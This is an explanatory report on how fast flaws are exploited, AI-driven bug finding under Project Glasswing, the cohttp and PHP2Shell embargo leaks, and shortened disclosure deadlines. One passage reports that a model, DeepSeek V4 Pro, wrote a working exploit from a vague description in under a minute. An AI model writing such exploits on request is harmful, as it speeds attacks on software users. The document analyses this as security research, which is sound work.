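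Zero Day Clock also sets negative times to zero before calculating its medians, and its methods page lists the creation of public demonstration code among its exploitation dates. Jericho quotes the project as saying elsewhere that such code doesn't count toward the time to exploit, and criticizes the project for not defining its terms. Whether the code counts matters because most public attack code isn't known to have been used. Mandiant knew of no attacks on 72% of the flaws disclosed in 2023 that had public code, according to Help Net Security.

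### What the dates in the catalogs record

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined how much of this can be checked with public data. They work at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, which runs an open database of flaws. For each flaw, their program gathers the dated records that describe it and takes the earliest date for each event, such as disclosure, patch or exploitation. It also links every date to its source, so anyone can trace a surprising result.

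On November 3, 2026, the database held evidence of exploitation for 3,758 flaws. It had a disclosure date for 98% of them, but a patch date for only 590 (15.7%). It had no dates for when people reported these flaws to the makers.

Many of the other flaws do have patches. A CVE record can name the repaired version and link to the fix, but its format has no field for the fix's release date. Red Hat and Microsoft publish these dates in machine-readable form, and they supplied 532 of the 590 dates. Only 58 came from other sources, so the data contain very little information about patches for the firewalls and other network devices that Mandiant describes as major targets.

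The exploitation dates look more complete, but most of them don't record an attack.

| What the earliest exploitation date records | Flaws |
|---|---|
| A catalog listed the flaw | 2,401 |
| A honeypot or similar sensor first detected an attack | 875 |
| Someone posted about exploitation on a Telegram channel | 343 |
| Another record repeated a catalog listing | 87 |
| Other reports | 50 |

A catalog may list a flaw days or years after someone has seen it attacked. Catalogs also add old flaws in large batches. CISA listed 287 on its catalog's first day, and Shadowserver, a nonprofit that runs honeypots, listed 324 in a single day when it imported its history in 2023. In CIRCL's data, 1,041 exploitation dates fall on days when a catalog added a large batch. Even a honeypot's date can be late, since its owner may have set it to watch for a flaw only after attacks began.

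Bonhomme and Dulaunoy then tried to compare the exploitation and patch dates of the 590 flaws that had both. They set aside 135 whose exploitation date fell on a batch day. For another 89, the two dates fell on the same day and at least one had no time of day, so the order was unclear. Of the remaining 366, the patch date came first in 307, by a median of 188 days, and the evidence of exploitation came first in 59, by a median of 7.6 days.

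The last figure, 7.6 days, is only a rough estimate of how long owners typically spend under attack without a fix. For 50 of the 59 flaws, the count starts when a catalog listed the flaw, and for 42 it ends when Red Hat released a repaired package. The interval is too short if attacks began well before the listing, and too long if the original developers published a fix months before Red Hat did. Nobody knows how large these errors are, so the true typical time could be shorter or longer than 7.6 days.

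The same caution applies to the 307 flaws with an earlier patch date. For most of them, the order of the dates probably shows only that a catalog listed the flaw long after its repair, not that attackers waited for the patch. The exploitation evidence came first in 16% of the cases that CIRCL could put in order, while Mandiant found zero-day attacks on 70% of its flaws from 2023. Both figures can be correct, because Mandiant searches for the earliest attack on a few selected flaws, while CIRCL uses whatever dates are in the public record.

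An error in CIRCL's first measurement, on October 28, 2026, shows how much the results depend on what is labeled an attack. The program that collected the exploitation dates had labeled each publication of attack code as an attack, and 40% of the dates were for such publications. After Bonhomme and Dulaunoy corrected the labels, the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" fell from 458 to 86. Among flaws patched after they were exploited, the median time from exploitation to patch fell from 39.5 days to 10.6.

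One catalog had also filled in 375 listing dates with the exact second of each CVE's publication. Accepting those dates would have raised the number of flaws that appeared to be exploited before disclosure from 69 to 157, most of them by a fraction of a second. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could find such errors because every date had a traceable source. They have a stake in the remedy they propose, since CIRCL develops the database software and Dulaunoy helped create the record format that they want publishers to adopt. But they published their code and the results for each flaw, which makes their work easier to check than a vendor's average.

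These corrections are as large as many of the trends that companies report. VulnCheck's median fell by a third between 2025 and the first half of 2026, while relabeling one source cut a CIRCL median by almost three quarters. VulnCheck's figures may be free of such errors, but a change in the catalog's sources or a batch of old flaws in 2025 could produce a similar fall. Rapid7's figures are more prone to these errors because they use the date of the CISA listing. Mandiant's analysts avoid some of the errors by looking for dated attacks, but outsiders can't recompute their series for the many flaws that have no public patch date.

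CIRCL's data run into November 2026 and are the most recent available. They don't show whether attackers sped up in the second half of the year, because Bonhomme and Dulaunoy pooled flaws from all years.

### What has changed, and whether AI changed it

The best-supported claim is that public evidence of exploitation now appears sooner after a flaw's publication than it did a few years ago. VulnCheck and Rapid7 both found this by comparing recent years within their own data, where changes in record keeping should matter less than they do over eight years. Part of the change is surely that defenders notice and list attacks faster. In Mandiant's data, the typical first attack already came before the patch in 2018–19, so the records don't show that it moved from after the patch to before it.

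Owners are taking longer to repair their systems. Patch Day Alert's *Everything is critical, so nothing is critical* cites the 2026 annual breach report from Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services. The median time to repair a flaw rose to 43 days, and organizations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog, down from 38% a year earlier. In Mandiant's 2023 sample, when attackers first exploited a flaw after its patch was released, they did so within a month more than half the time. An owner who takes 43 days is therefore often too late, even if attackers have not sped up since 2023.

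AI can't explain most of the fall in the published series, because Mandiant's mean had already dropped from 63 days to 5 by 2023, before the first experiments in which agents exploited published flaws. Charrier and colleagues suggest that at least some of the speed comes from groups linked to China getting better at developing exploits and sharing them with each other. These groups used to guard their exploits closely, but more and more of them now attack the same flaw soon after its disclosure.

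The evidence for 2026 is mixed. Pu and colleagues' agent needed an average of 12 minutes to get from a Linux fix to a program that triggered the flaw, so at least some attackers could be working much faster than before. VulnCheck's shorter median is consistent with this, but its steady count of about 200 flaws exploited within a month fits only if something other than the time it takes to write an exploit limits attackers, such as the number of worthwhile targets. Catalog entries record that someone attacked a flaw, but not whether a person or a model wrote the exploit, so these data alone can't show whether models are speeding up attacks.

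A better test would compare easy flaws with hard ones. Two flaws from 2023, one in a WordPress payment plugin and one in Fortinet's network devices, both had severity scores of 9.8 out of 10. Attackers began using the WordPress flaw the day after someone published an exploit. With the Fortinet flaw, almost three months passed between the first public exploit and the first known attack, according to prog.world. Mandiant's analysts attributed the difference to the Fortinet flaw being much harder to exploit reliably, because an attacker had to get past several layers of protection. If agents now do this work for attackers, delays like Fortinet's should be shrinking toward a day, even if the average for all flaws hardly changes.

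## What happened when some firms got a stronger bug-finding model first

If a software maker finds and fixes a flaw before anyone else finds it, users who install the fix no longer depend on the flaw staying hidden. In April 2026 a group of large companies got a much better tool for finding flaws than their competitors had. Comparing the two groups gives a more direct test of AI's effect than the exploitation catalogs, which mix all companies together.

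### Who had the model

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own and open-source software. The unreleased model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself, and mentions over 40 other organizations without naming them. The model found some long-hidden flaws, including one that had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years. Automated tests had run the flawed line of code five million times without catching the problem.

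IBM joined Project Glasswing in May. On June 2 Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By August, business customers could have a newer model, Mythos 5, scan their code without access to the model itself, as SecurityWeek reported. In October Anthropic opened three tiers of access to vetted security professionals.

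Chinese and Russian firms could not join at any stage. Anthropic doesn't offer its services in either country, and since September 2025 it had also barred companies with majority owners there. Independent researchers could use only public models.

### How the study compares firms

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares vulnerability disclosures for Glasswing's twelve launch partners and IBM with those for 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. It uses difference-in-differences, which measures how much each group changed after the launch and attributes only the difference to the model. If disclosures double in the first group and rise by a quarter in the second, the method attributes a 60% rise to the model, because 2 divided by 1.25 is 1.6. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a better public scanner, cancels out. The method assumes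 that disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing.

Mosk chose Chinese firms for comparison because firms elsewhere may have gained access in June, and because Chinese firms make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems. The Chinese firms did have AI tools, but weaker ones, so the study measures the advantage of a stronger model over weaker models. On ExploitBench, a test of writing working exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2, one of the two most capable Chinese models, scored 21.4.

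### Disclosures, repairs and outside researchers

The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to those of the Chinese firms. For a firm that had been publishing 29 flaws a month, that meant about 36 more. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%. The increase included subtle mistakes that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check. Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar jump in serious flaws at 21 large organizations.

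The firms don't seem to have been clearing out old reports. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months didn't change.

At the average firm, the number of published bugs found by its own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32, which accounts for about a third of the total increase. Reports from outside the firm tripled and account for about 42%. Some of these may have come from other companies with access to the model, but the firms' own searches don't explain the whole rise.

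Glasswing firms took no longer to fix flaws than before, relative to other makers, although the large number of findings could have slowed repairs. Mosk measured this using records from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' findings to makers and publishes them once a fix is out. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still shipped fixes for the Glasswing firms' flaws within a median of one day.

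These records cover only flaws that someone fixed and published. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Mosk's estimate works out to about 470 extra disclosures a month for the 13 firms, so many flaws may have been found but not yet fixed or published.

Outside researchers shifted their attention from Glasswing firms' code to other firms' code. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who had received credit for a flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers with no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms, and were just as likely to be active in a given month. Hackers behave the same way in Park and Park's model, where they have a better chance of being first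 in a less crowded system. This shift would bring more friendly scrutiny to software that had depended on being overlooked.

The effect is small in absolute terms, at about one fewer Glasswing flaw every two years for a researcher who had mostly worked on that code. Part of it may be the continuation of a decline that began in 2025.

### Why a smaller share doesn't mean fewer attacks

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. Most of the fall came from zero-days, which suggests that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did.

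But the number of exploited flaws did not measurably change. Mosk tested this against 26 large non-Chinese firms, using flaws published up to May 2026. Before the launch, the 13 Glasswing firms published about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them (1.9%) within three months. If the firms publish two thirds more flaws, about 570, and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to 1.1% even though the software's users face as many exploited flaws as before.

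This dilution alone lowers the share of zero-days by 40%. The measured fall relative to the 26 firms was again about two thirds, but its margin of error includes 40%. Scanning also lowers the share almost automatically, since it mostly finds flaws that nobody is attacking, whereas many zero-days become public because somebody detected an attack.

Defenders win the race only if they remove flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, which should reduce the number of zero-days. The number did not fall, but a fall would have been hard to detect. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, and before the launch, attackers had probably developed most of the ones they used between April and September. The estimates for all exploited flaws are also imprecise, and the change in the number exploited within three months could be anywhere from a fall of about two thirds to a rise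 of almost 40%.

The study better supports the more modest claim that publishing many more flaws did not cause a large increase in attacks. Public attack code against the 26 firms did increase by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most profitable flaws, which would also fit VulnCheck's steady count of about 200 flaws exploited within a month.

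The study cannot show whether attackers got faster. Only five Glasswing flaws from the launch period were first exploited in the 90 days after disclosure, which is too few to estimate a typical delay.

### How well the comparison holds up

Anthropic did not choose the firms at random. They are among the world's largest software makers and might have pulled ahead of Chinese router makers even without the model. Several checks count against that explanation. The groups were not clearly diverging before 2026, rerunning the analysis with a false launch date one year earlier shows no effect, and leaving out any single firm changes the result little.

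In another check, Mosk allowed for a separate change from February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a public model that Chinese firms couldn't use either. This reduced the estimated rise linked to Mythos Preview from about 120% to 63%. The 63% estimate may be too low, because launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March.

Disclosures rose only about 40% relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms, with a wide margin of error. That comparison covers just two months after the launch. Mosk's list of the 26 also includes Cloudflare, which Anthropic's May update describes as a partner that had already found 2,000 bugs. Others on the list may be among the 40 or so organizations that Anthropic didn't name. Any overlap would make the measured effect too small.

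Disclosure rules also differ. Chinese law requires makers to report flaws to a ministry within two days and forbids researchers to publish details before a fix exists. A constant difference doesn't bias the result, but a tightening of the rules in April would have, and Mosk found no sign of one. After the launch, Chinese makers themselves published about 62 flaws a month, up from 46, and more independent researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products. These checks would miss flaws that the authorities kept out of every public database.

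The Chinese firms are a poorer benchmark for attacks. For exploited flaws in their products, the first evidence of exploitation appears a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for Glasswing firms. In the study's main window, only eight Chinese flaws had evidence of exploitation within three months. Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share "suggestive rather than established", partly because so few firms got the model first.

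The study also has no data on whether users installed the fixes. Verizon's median repair time of 43 days suggests that many users remained exposed for weeks after a maker released a fix.

### Counting what the model found

According to Garrity, only 126 of the 23,019 findings Anthropic had announced had become published CVEs by July 2026, and attackers had exploited one of those CVEs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic by November 9, two of them exploited.

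These figures are compatible with Mosk's because they mostly describe different software. The 23,019 findings came from Anthropic's own scans of open-source projects. As KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products never enter Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic announced at least 129,000 verified flaws of this kind from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and outsiders can't check it.

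The 126 CVEs are also not a success rate, because the dashboard's total includes every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). The table shows how many got further, in the dashboard's first figures and its latest. The first figures come from Coopersmith (2026), who quoted them at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the latest come from Anthropic (2026).

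| Findings in open-source code | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

VulnCheck counts fewer fixes, 217, because it includes only those marked in the public ledger, which omits most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends. By either count, far fewer flaws have been fixed than found. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

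The quality of the findings is also in dispute. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate bugs and judged 94.2% to be real, but that figure includes bugs that were already known and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Maintainers can be stricter. Anthropic's scanner produced 34 published reports about curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's developers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine.

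Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it matches another of its own findings. The jump in duplicates from 2 in September to about 1,700 in November therefore doesn't show that other people are finding the same flaws while reports wait, though VulnCheck also cites it as a sign of this. A few better examples of rediscovery come from June, when VulnCheck noticed that some flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them. In one case, another group, AISLE, had found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

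By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the findings they reviewed had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest are duplicates or already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed bugs remain unreported for lack of capacity. Finding the unreported bugs has not yet made users safer, because their protection still depends on nobody else finding them. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

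## Cases in which a hint or a leak preceded the fix

Until a fix is ready, users depend on everyone who knows about the flaw to keep it secret. In two cases from 2026, information got out before the fix, and people who worked on the fixes described what followed. Both cases bear on a claim several security writers took up that year, that a rumor alone is now enough for an attacker to find a flaw.

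### Ten minutes after a public fix

In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, received a private report of a path traversal flaw in cohttp, a free library he maintains for handling web traffic in programs written in the OCaml language. Such flaws can let visitors read files outside a website's public folder. He opened a fix for public review, as open-source projects usually do. Review normally takes a few days, and he considered it reasonable to release a fix within a week or two.

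About ten minutes later, his website was getting requests that tried to exploit this type of flaw. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes the site owner's conclusion that "automated watchers are keeping an eye on public repositories".

Madhavapeddy also tested how much an attacker would need to know. tl;dr sec's *Bug Rumors → Exploits, Version Control DFIR, Agentic Worms* reports that Claude Fable refused to help, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, wrote an exploit from a vague description in under a minute. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him saying he could have exploited the flaw well before the public patch "just by knowing roughly what it was about".

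The claim about rumors rests on his own test. The requests to his website are not evidence about rumors, since anyone who attacked it because of the fix could read the whole fix. Writers have tended to conflate these two observations.

### Whether the fix caused the probes

Scanners constantly try path traversal on websites, and they can arrive quickly without a fix to prompt them. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) describes a decoy that imitated a newly popular AI assistant and received its first probes within minutes.

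Whether ten minutes is surprising depends on how often Madhavapeddy's site normally receives such visits. If they arrive at random, at an average of n a day, the chance of at least one in a given ten-minute period is 1 − exp(−n/144). That is 0.7% for one visit a day, 7% for ten, and 50% for a hundred. Willison and tl;dr sec both repeat the ten-minute figure without giving the site's normal rate.

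Server logs from the weeks before the fix would show that rate. The range of flaws each visitor tried could also help, since a general scanner tries many kinds in one visit, while someone reacting to the fix would have reason to try only the one it repaired. The best evidence would be a control, like the unlogged websites in the certificate experiments. If similar sites that don't use cohttp received the same requests at the same time, the fix was probably not the cause.

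Automated watching is feasible. One programmer who discussed Madhavapeddy's post had built a tool that monitors code changes and picks out disguised security fixes, quite reliably with recent models. Pu and colleagues' agent took about 12 minutes to work back from a Linux fix, so ten minutes is plausible for a simpler flaw. It is therefore believable that the probes were a response to the fix, but this is unproven.

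Madhavapeddy's own test is better evidence because he controlled what the model was told. But it covers only one flaw, and he already knew the answer when he wrote the description. A run without a hint would have made a useful comparison. Some programmers suspected that a model told about an invented flaw would often find a real one. If they are right, a hint mostly gives people a reason to look, and the flaw was already poorly hidden. Others pointed out that researchers have always used fixes and overheard remarks to work out attacks, although this used to take skilled people days or weeks.

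Willison cites a comment by Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, as confirmation of the problem. The project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026, and about three quarters of them contained something worth examining. This suggests that flaws have become easier to find. But the reports came from people disclosing flaws, so they aren't evidence that attackers watch for fixes.

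Madhavapeddy saw problems with each remedy he considered, according to tl;dr sec. GitHub lets developers prepare a fix in a temporary private copy of a project, but the project's automated tests don't run there. Google can continuously send fixes to Chrome users because Chrome is a single program, whereas a library is included in many products that other people control. Cloud companies can block attacks on their customers before a fix arrives, but open-source projects have no shared service that does this.

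### Two flaws in PHP

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the history of one of the two flaws goes back to a 2024 security audit. PHP's engineers couldn't agree on how to fix it without breaking other people's software. They knew of no way to use it to take over a server, so the work kept stalling.

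AI-assisted reviews changed their minds. The security company Calif found one of the flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, independently found both (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits also came across the flaws in audits. After Calif's report reached PHP on August 11, it was clear that an outsider could run code on a server without logging in, and the security team made the fix its top priority.

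*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) reports that the fix for the older flaw changed 390 files. Close to 100 vendors were preparing to ship the repairs, and the plan was to announce everything on October 22. Even if each of 100 organizations has just a 1% chance of leaking the secret, independently of the others, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

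*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) summarizes an account by Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software company Chainguard. On October 16, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the same problem with its own tools and a leading AI model, using only a basic request to look for serious flaws in PHP. It received the full details the next day and confirmed that some of its findings matched.

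The hint only named the product, and it probably didn't help the model find the flaws, since several other groups had already found them in ordinary audits. It did give Chainguard a reason to search PHP that night, which was enough because models could already find these flaws. That so many groups found them in so short a time also suggests a rediscovery rate far above RAND's 5.7% a year, at least for famous software that many people are examining with similar tools.

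Rumors of the flaws spread on October 19 and 20. An anonymous post described them, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. Both soon came down, but copies kept circulating. The security company watchTowr then confirmed that the flaws were real and posted their CVE numbers. PHP's developers moved the release a day earlier, to 14:00 UTC on October 21.

Chainguard released repaired versions more than six hours before that. Lorenc said that other companies had confirmed attackers using the flaws. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that people had only been probing. The foundation also complained that attackers could now study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Barnes sides with the foundation, arguing that no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it, because someone is always probing.

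That argument doesn't address another of Lorenc's reasons, that Chainguard had needed little effort to find the flaw and build an exploit. An attacker who heard the rumors might have needed no more. Still, the early release gave Chainguard's users a head start of only six hours, during which attackers could study the fix to use against everyone else.

### When the attacks began

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to October 17. PHP's security team released the fix four days later and knew of no working exploit at the time. Both accounts can be right, because the early attempts may have failed.

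*PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects statements from Amazon, which runs decoys, and from the security company Dream. The table combines these statements with two other decoy records, OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026).

| Date | Event | Time from the release |
|---|---|---|
| October 17 | Someone tried an exploit on an Amazon decoy; it may not have worked on a real server | 4 days before |
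| October 20 | OffSeq's decoys, which nobody could have exploited, received a request that looked like an attack | 16 hours before |
| October 24 | A researcher reported successful attacks on his decoy | 3 days after |
| October 25 | Dream found traces of a campaign that had taken over 25 servers | 4 days after |
| October 28 | GreyNoise recorded the first successful attack on its decoys | 7 days after |

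PHP's time to exploit was −4 days if measured to the first attempt, or about 3 days if measured to the first confirmed success, and less if Dream's attackers had started earlier. A company that averages times to exploit across many flaws has to choose between these measures for each one, and here the choice determines whether the flaws count as zero-days.

The public rumors can't explain the attempt on October 17, because they began two days later. Amazon didn't know how the attacker had learned of the flaws. Someone who knew about them may have told the attacker, or the attacker may have found a flaw independently, as Chainguard did the night before.

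### How much harm followed

Attackers made many attempts on decoys but rarely succeeded. By the morning of October 26, a research group in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 exploitation requests from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. GreyNoise counted about 209,000 attempts by October 28 and confirmed two successes, both from one address. Attackers had broken into one researcher's decoy by October 24, but he had deliberately made it easy to exploit. His results prove that the attack could work, but not that it worked reliably elsewhere.

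On October 26 there was still no public report of a successful attack on a real organization. Palo Alto Networks had linked a break-in at a European government agency to the PHP flaws, but withdrew the claim two days later because it couldn't confirm how the attackers got in. On October 28, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls. This is probably the campaign Dream discovered on October 25. Dream said the campaign was AI-assisted and combined the PHP exploit with one against the operating system's kernel.

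Tsai passes on one explanation for the small number of victims, which is that the attack works on a quiet test machine but often fails on a busy server. Trail of Bits reportedly has an unreleased exploit that works on busy servers too. If so, many unrepaired sites were protected in those weeks because few people could build a reliable attack. Pavlovic described this sort of protection, which lasts only until someone publishes a working method.

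The response may also have prevented attacks, which makes it hard to judge whether the alarm was excessive. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21, and the hosting company DreamHost installed the fix across its whole network. On December 3, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the episode had been an emergency or "mass hysteria".

The network company Cisco estimated that about half of all vulnerable PHP systems may never get an official fix. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of which reported versions too old to receive one.

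### What a partial leak tells each side

According to Daubois, the rumors about PHP got the severity right but most of the details wrong. The most repeated advice was to turn off a particular setting, which helped with only one of the two flaws. None of the write-ups Daubois had read mentioned the stopgap that PHP's advisory listed first for the other flaw. An administrator who followed the popular advice could easily have believed that a vulnerable server was safe.

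A wrong detail slows attackers much less than defenders, because an attacker's agent can test one guess on a private copy of the software and move on to the next. A vague leak therefore tends to help attackers more than defenders, who need to know exactly what to change. OpenAI similarly warned in the response plan it drew from the PHP case that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability".

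### What single cases can prove

With cohttp, the public had the complete fix from the start, and none of the accounts mentions a break-in. With PHP, people outside the embargo first learned which product was affected, then how serious the flaws were, and finally, from Chainguard's early release, what the fix looked like. Attackers then compromised about two dozen systems.

Copy Fail, the Linux flaw from earlier in the year, is a third case. Its fix was public for four weeks and drew little notice, but attack code appeared within a day of the announcement. Together, the cases suggest that a hint matters mainly because it shows people where to look. Technical detail may add little once a capable model is searching the right program.

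If Lorenc's and Madhavapeddy's accounts are accurate, an outsider can sometimes find a flaw within hours even when its details are kept private. Both men had a point to make, since Lorenc was defending an unpopular decision and Madhavapeddy was calling for changes to open-source practice. But others could repeat the test on old flaws without an attacker's cooperation.

We can learn very little from single cases about how often a hint or leak precedes a fix, because people write about embargoes only when they fail. Lorenc says that Chainguard had been working through hundreds of disclosures a day for three months, which would be well over 10,000 in total. Few of those can have been as serious as the PHP flaws, but hardly any made the news. OpenAI was also handling several other significant flaws when it wrote about PHP.

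The cases also don't show how much harm the leaks caused. According to Arghire, mass activity against PHP began shortly after the patches came out. Without a leak, it would probably have begun just a day later. To measure the effect, researchers would need records of many embargoes, including those that held, showing how many people knew about each flaw and when the first working attack appeared. They could then compare flaws that leaked with equally serious ones that didn't.

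## How disclosure deadlines have changed and why

Two well-known organizations that look for security flaws changed their rules without waiting for such records. On November 13, 2026, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, announced shorter disclosure deadlines. Anthropic followed three days later. Both believe that outsiders are now much more likely to find a privately reported flaw before the product's maker fixes it.

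### Why researchers set deadlines

After a researcher reports a flaw privately, usually only the product's maker can fix it, and the maker may delay. Open Source Security (2026), a blog, points out that the less severe a flaw is, the more easily a company can put off the repair. A commentary in The Stack criticizes some companies for accepting researchers' findings but forbidding them to discuss the work, apparently to avoid headlines. A deadline gives the maker time to repair the flaw and preserves the researcher's right to publish.

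A deadline has little force if researchers give way whenever a maker objects. Google enforced its 90-day deadline strictly, and in 2015, according to Tech Brew, this led it to disclose a flaw and caused a dispute with Microsoft.

According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the older policies assumed that people would write fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. RAND's study supports the second assumption for the years before 2017, because outsiders typically found and published less than 1% of the stockpiled flaws in a 90-day period.

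From 2021, Project Zero followed a "90 + 30" rule: it gave a product's maker 90 days to release a fix and, if the maker met that deadline, published the details 30 days after the fix. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes a similar rule. The extra month gives users time to install the update, but it helps only if attackers can't easily work out the flaw from the fix.

### Project Zero's fixed date

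Under Project Zero's new policy, "Full X", the team publishes the details of a flaw X days after reporting it to the vendor. X is currently 90. In an example from Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team publishes the details on day 90 whether the vendor ships a fix on day 47 or never ships one. Users get no extra time to install a fix that arrives late. X will fall to 60 on February 2, 2027, and to 30 on January 3, 2028.

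Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argues that language models help attackers find and exploit flaws faster and make it more likely that several people will find the same flaw during an embargo. Models have also made it much quicker to work back from a fix to an attack. Silvanovich now treats the time this takes as zero, an assumption described in the announcement as "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". If attackers are that fast, keeping the details quiet for a month after a fix gives users a false sense of secrecy.

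Zero is still an exaggeration, because Pu and colleagues' agent failed on 44 of 100 Linux fixes in a single run, and its successes were crashes, not complete attacks. But users take weeks to install updates, so attackers who need a few days can cause the same problem.

Project Zero also finds more flaws now, several a week in products where it once found a few a year. Under the old rule, its staff often exchanged several messages with a maker to agree on whether a flaw counted as fixed. This is hard to settle when the maker has temporarily switched off the affected code or when outsiders can't see the code. With a fixed date, nobody has to settle this before publication, and both sides can automate the process.

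Project Zero makes a few exceptions. It publishes after seven days if attackers are already using a flaw, and earlier than planned if the maker asks. If someone else publishes the details first, the announcement says that Project Zero "may" do the same, while the standing policy says it will do so immediately. The team can also delay publication to prevent very large-scale harm. It has done this only five times in 12 years, including for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

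Silvanovich chose a gradual change after asking the makers that receive the most reports for comments. They worried most that suddenly shortening the deadline would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while makers were still improving their repair processes. They also thought that a very strict deadline would push Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones from others, and that makers with no hope of meeting it might stop trying.

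Project Zero still publishes the maker's name, the product and the report date soon after it reports a flaw. This seemed harmless when an expert needed weeks to find the flaw. The PHP case suggests that a product's name can now be enough to prompt a successful search, though each name may draw little attention on a list that gains several entries a week.

### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

Anthropic's new deadlines apply to reports it sends on or after January 1, 2027. It will publish flaws of high or critical severity after 30 days and all others after 45, down from 90 for both. If a maintainer doesn't answer the first report, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will normally keep full technical details private for 30 days after a fix, down from 45.

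Anthropic gives reasons similar to Silvanovich's: when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and models can now help write the fix. Anthropic reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but neither announcement gives a rate. The benefit of a shorter deadline depends heavily on that rate. If outsiders would find half of all flaws within 90 days, cutting the deadline to 30 days reduces the chance that they find a given flaw before the deadline from 50% to 21%. At RAND's yearly rate, the same cut reduces that chance only from 1.4% to 0.5%.

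Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* leaves more room for judgment than Project Zero's policy. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. When attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline is seven days, with seven more available on request. Anthropic will also agree on separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems, and for flaws that require changing a technical standard.

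The new deadlines don't cover findings that no human has reviewed, and Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic did not say which deadline those follow. This could affect many findings. According to Anthropic's dashboard, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports it had sent by November 2 went to maintainers without a check by an outside firm. Anthropic's own staff may have reviewed some of them, so outsiders can't tell how many similar reports will have a deadline in 2027.

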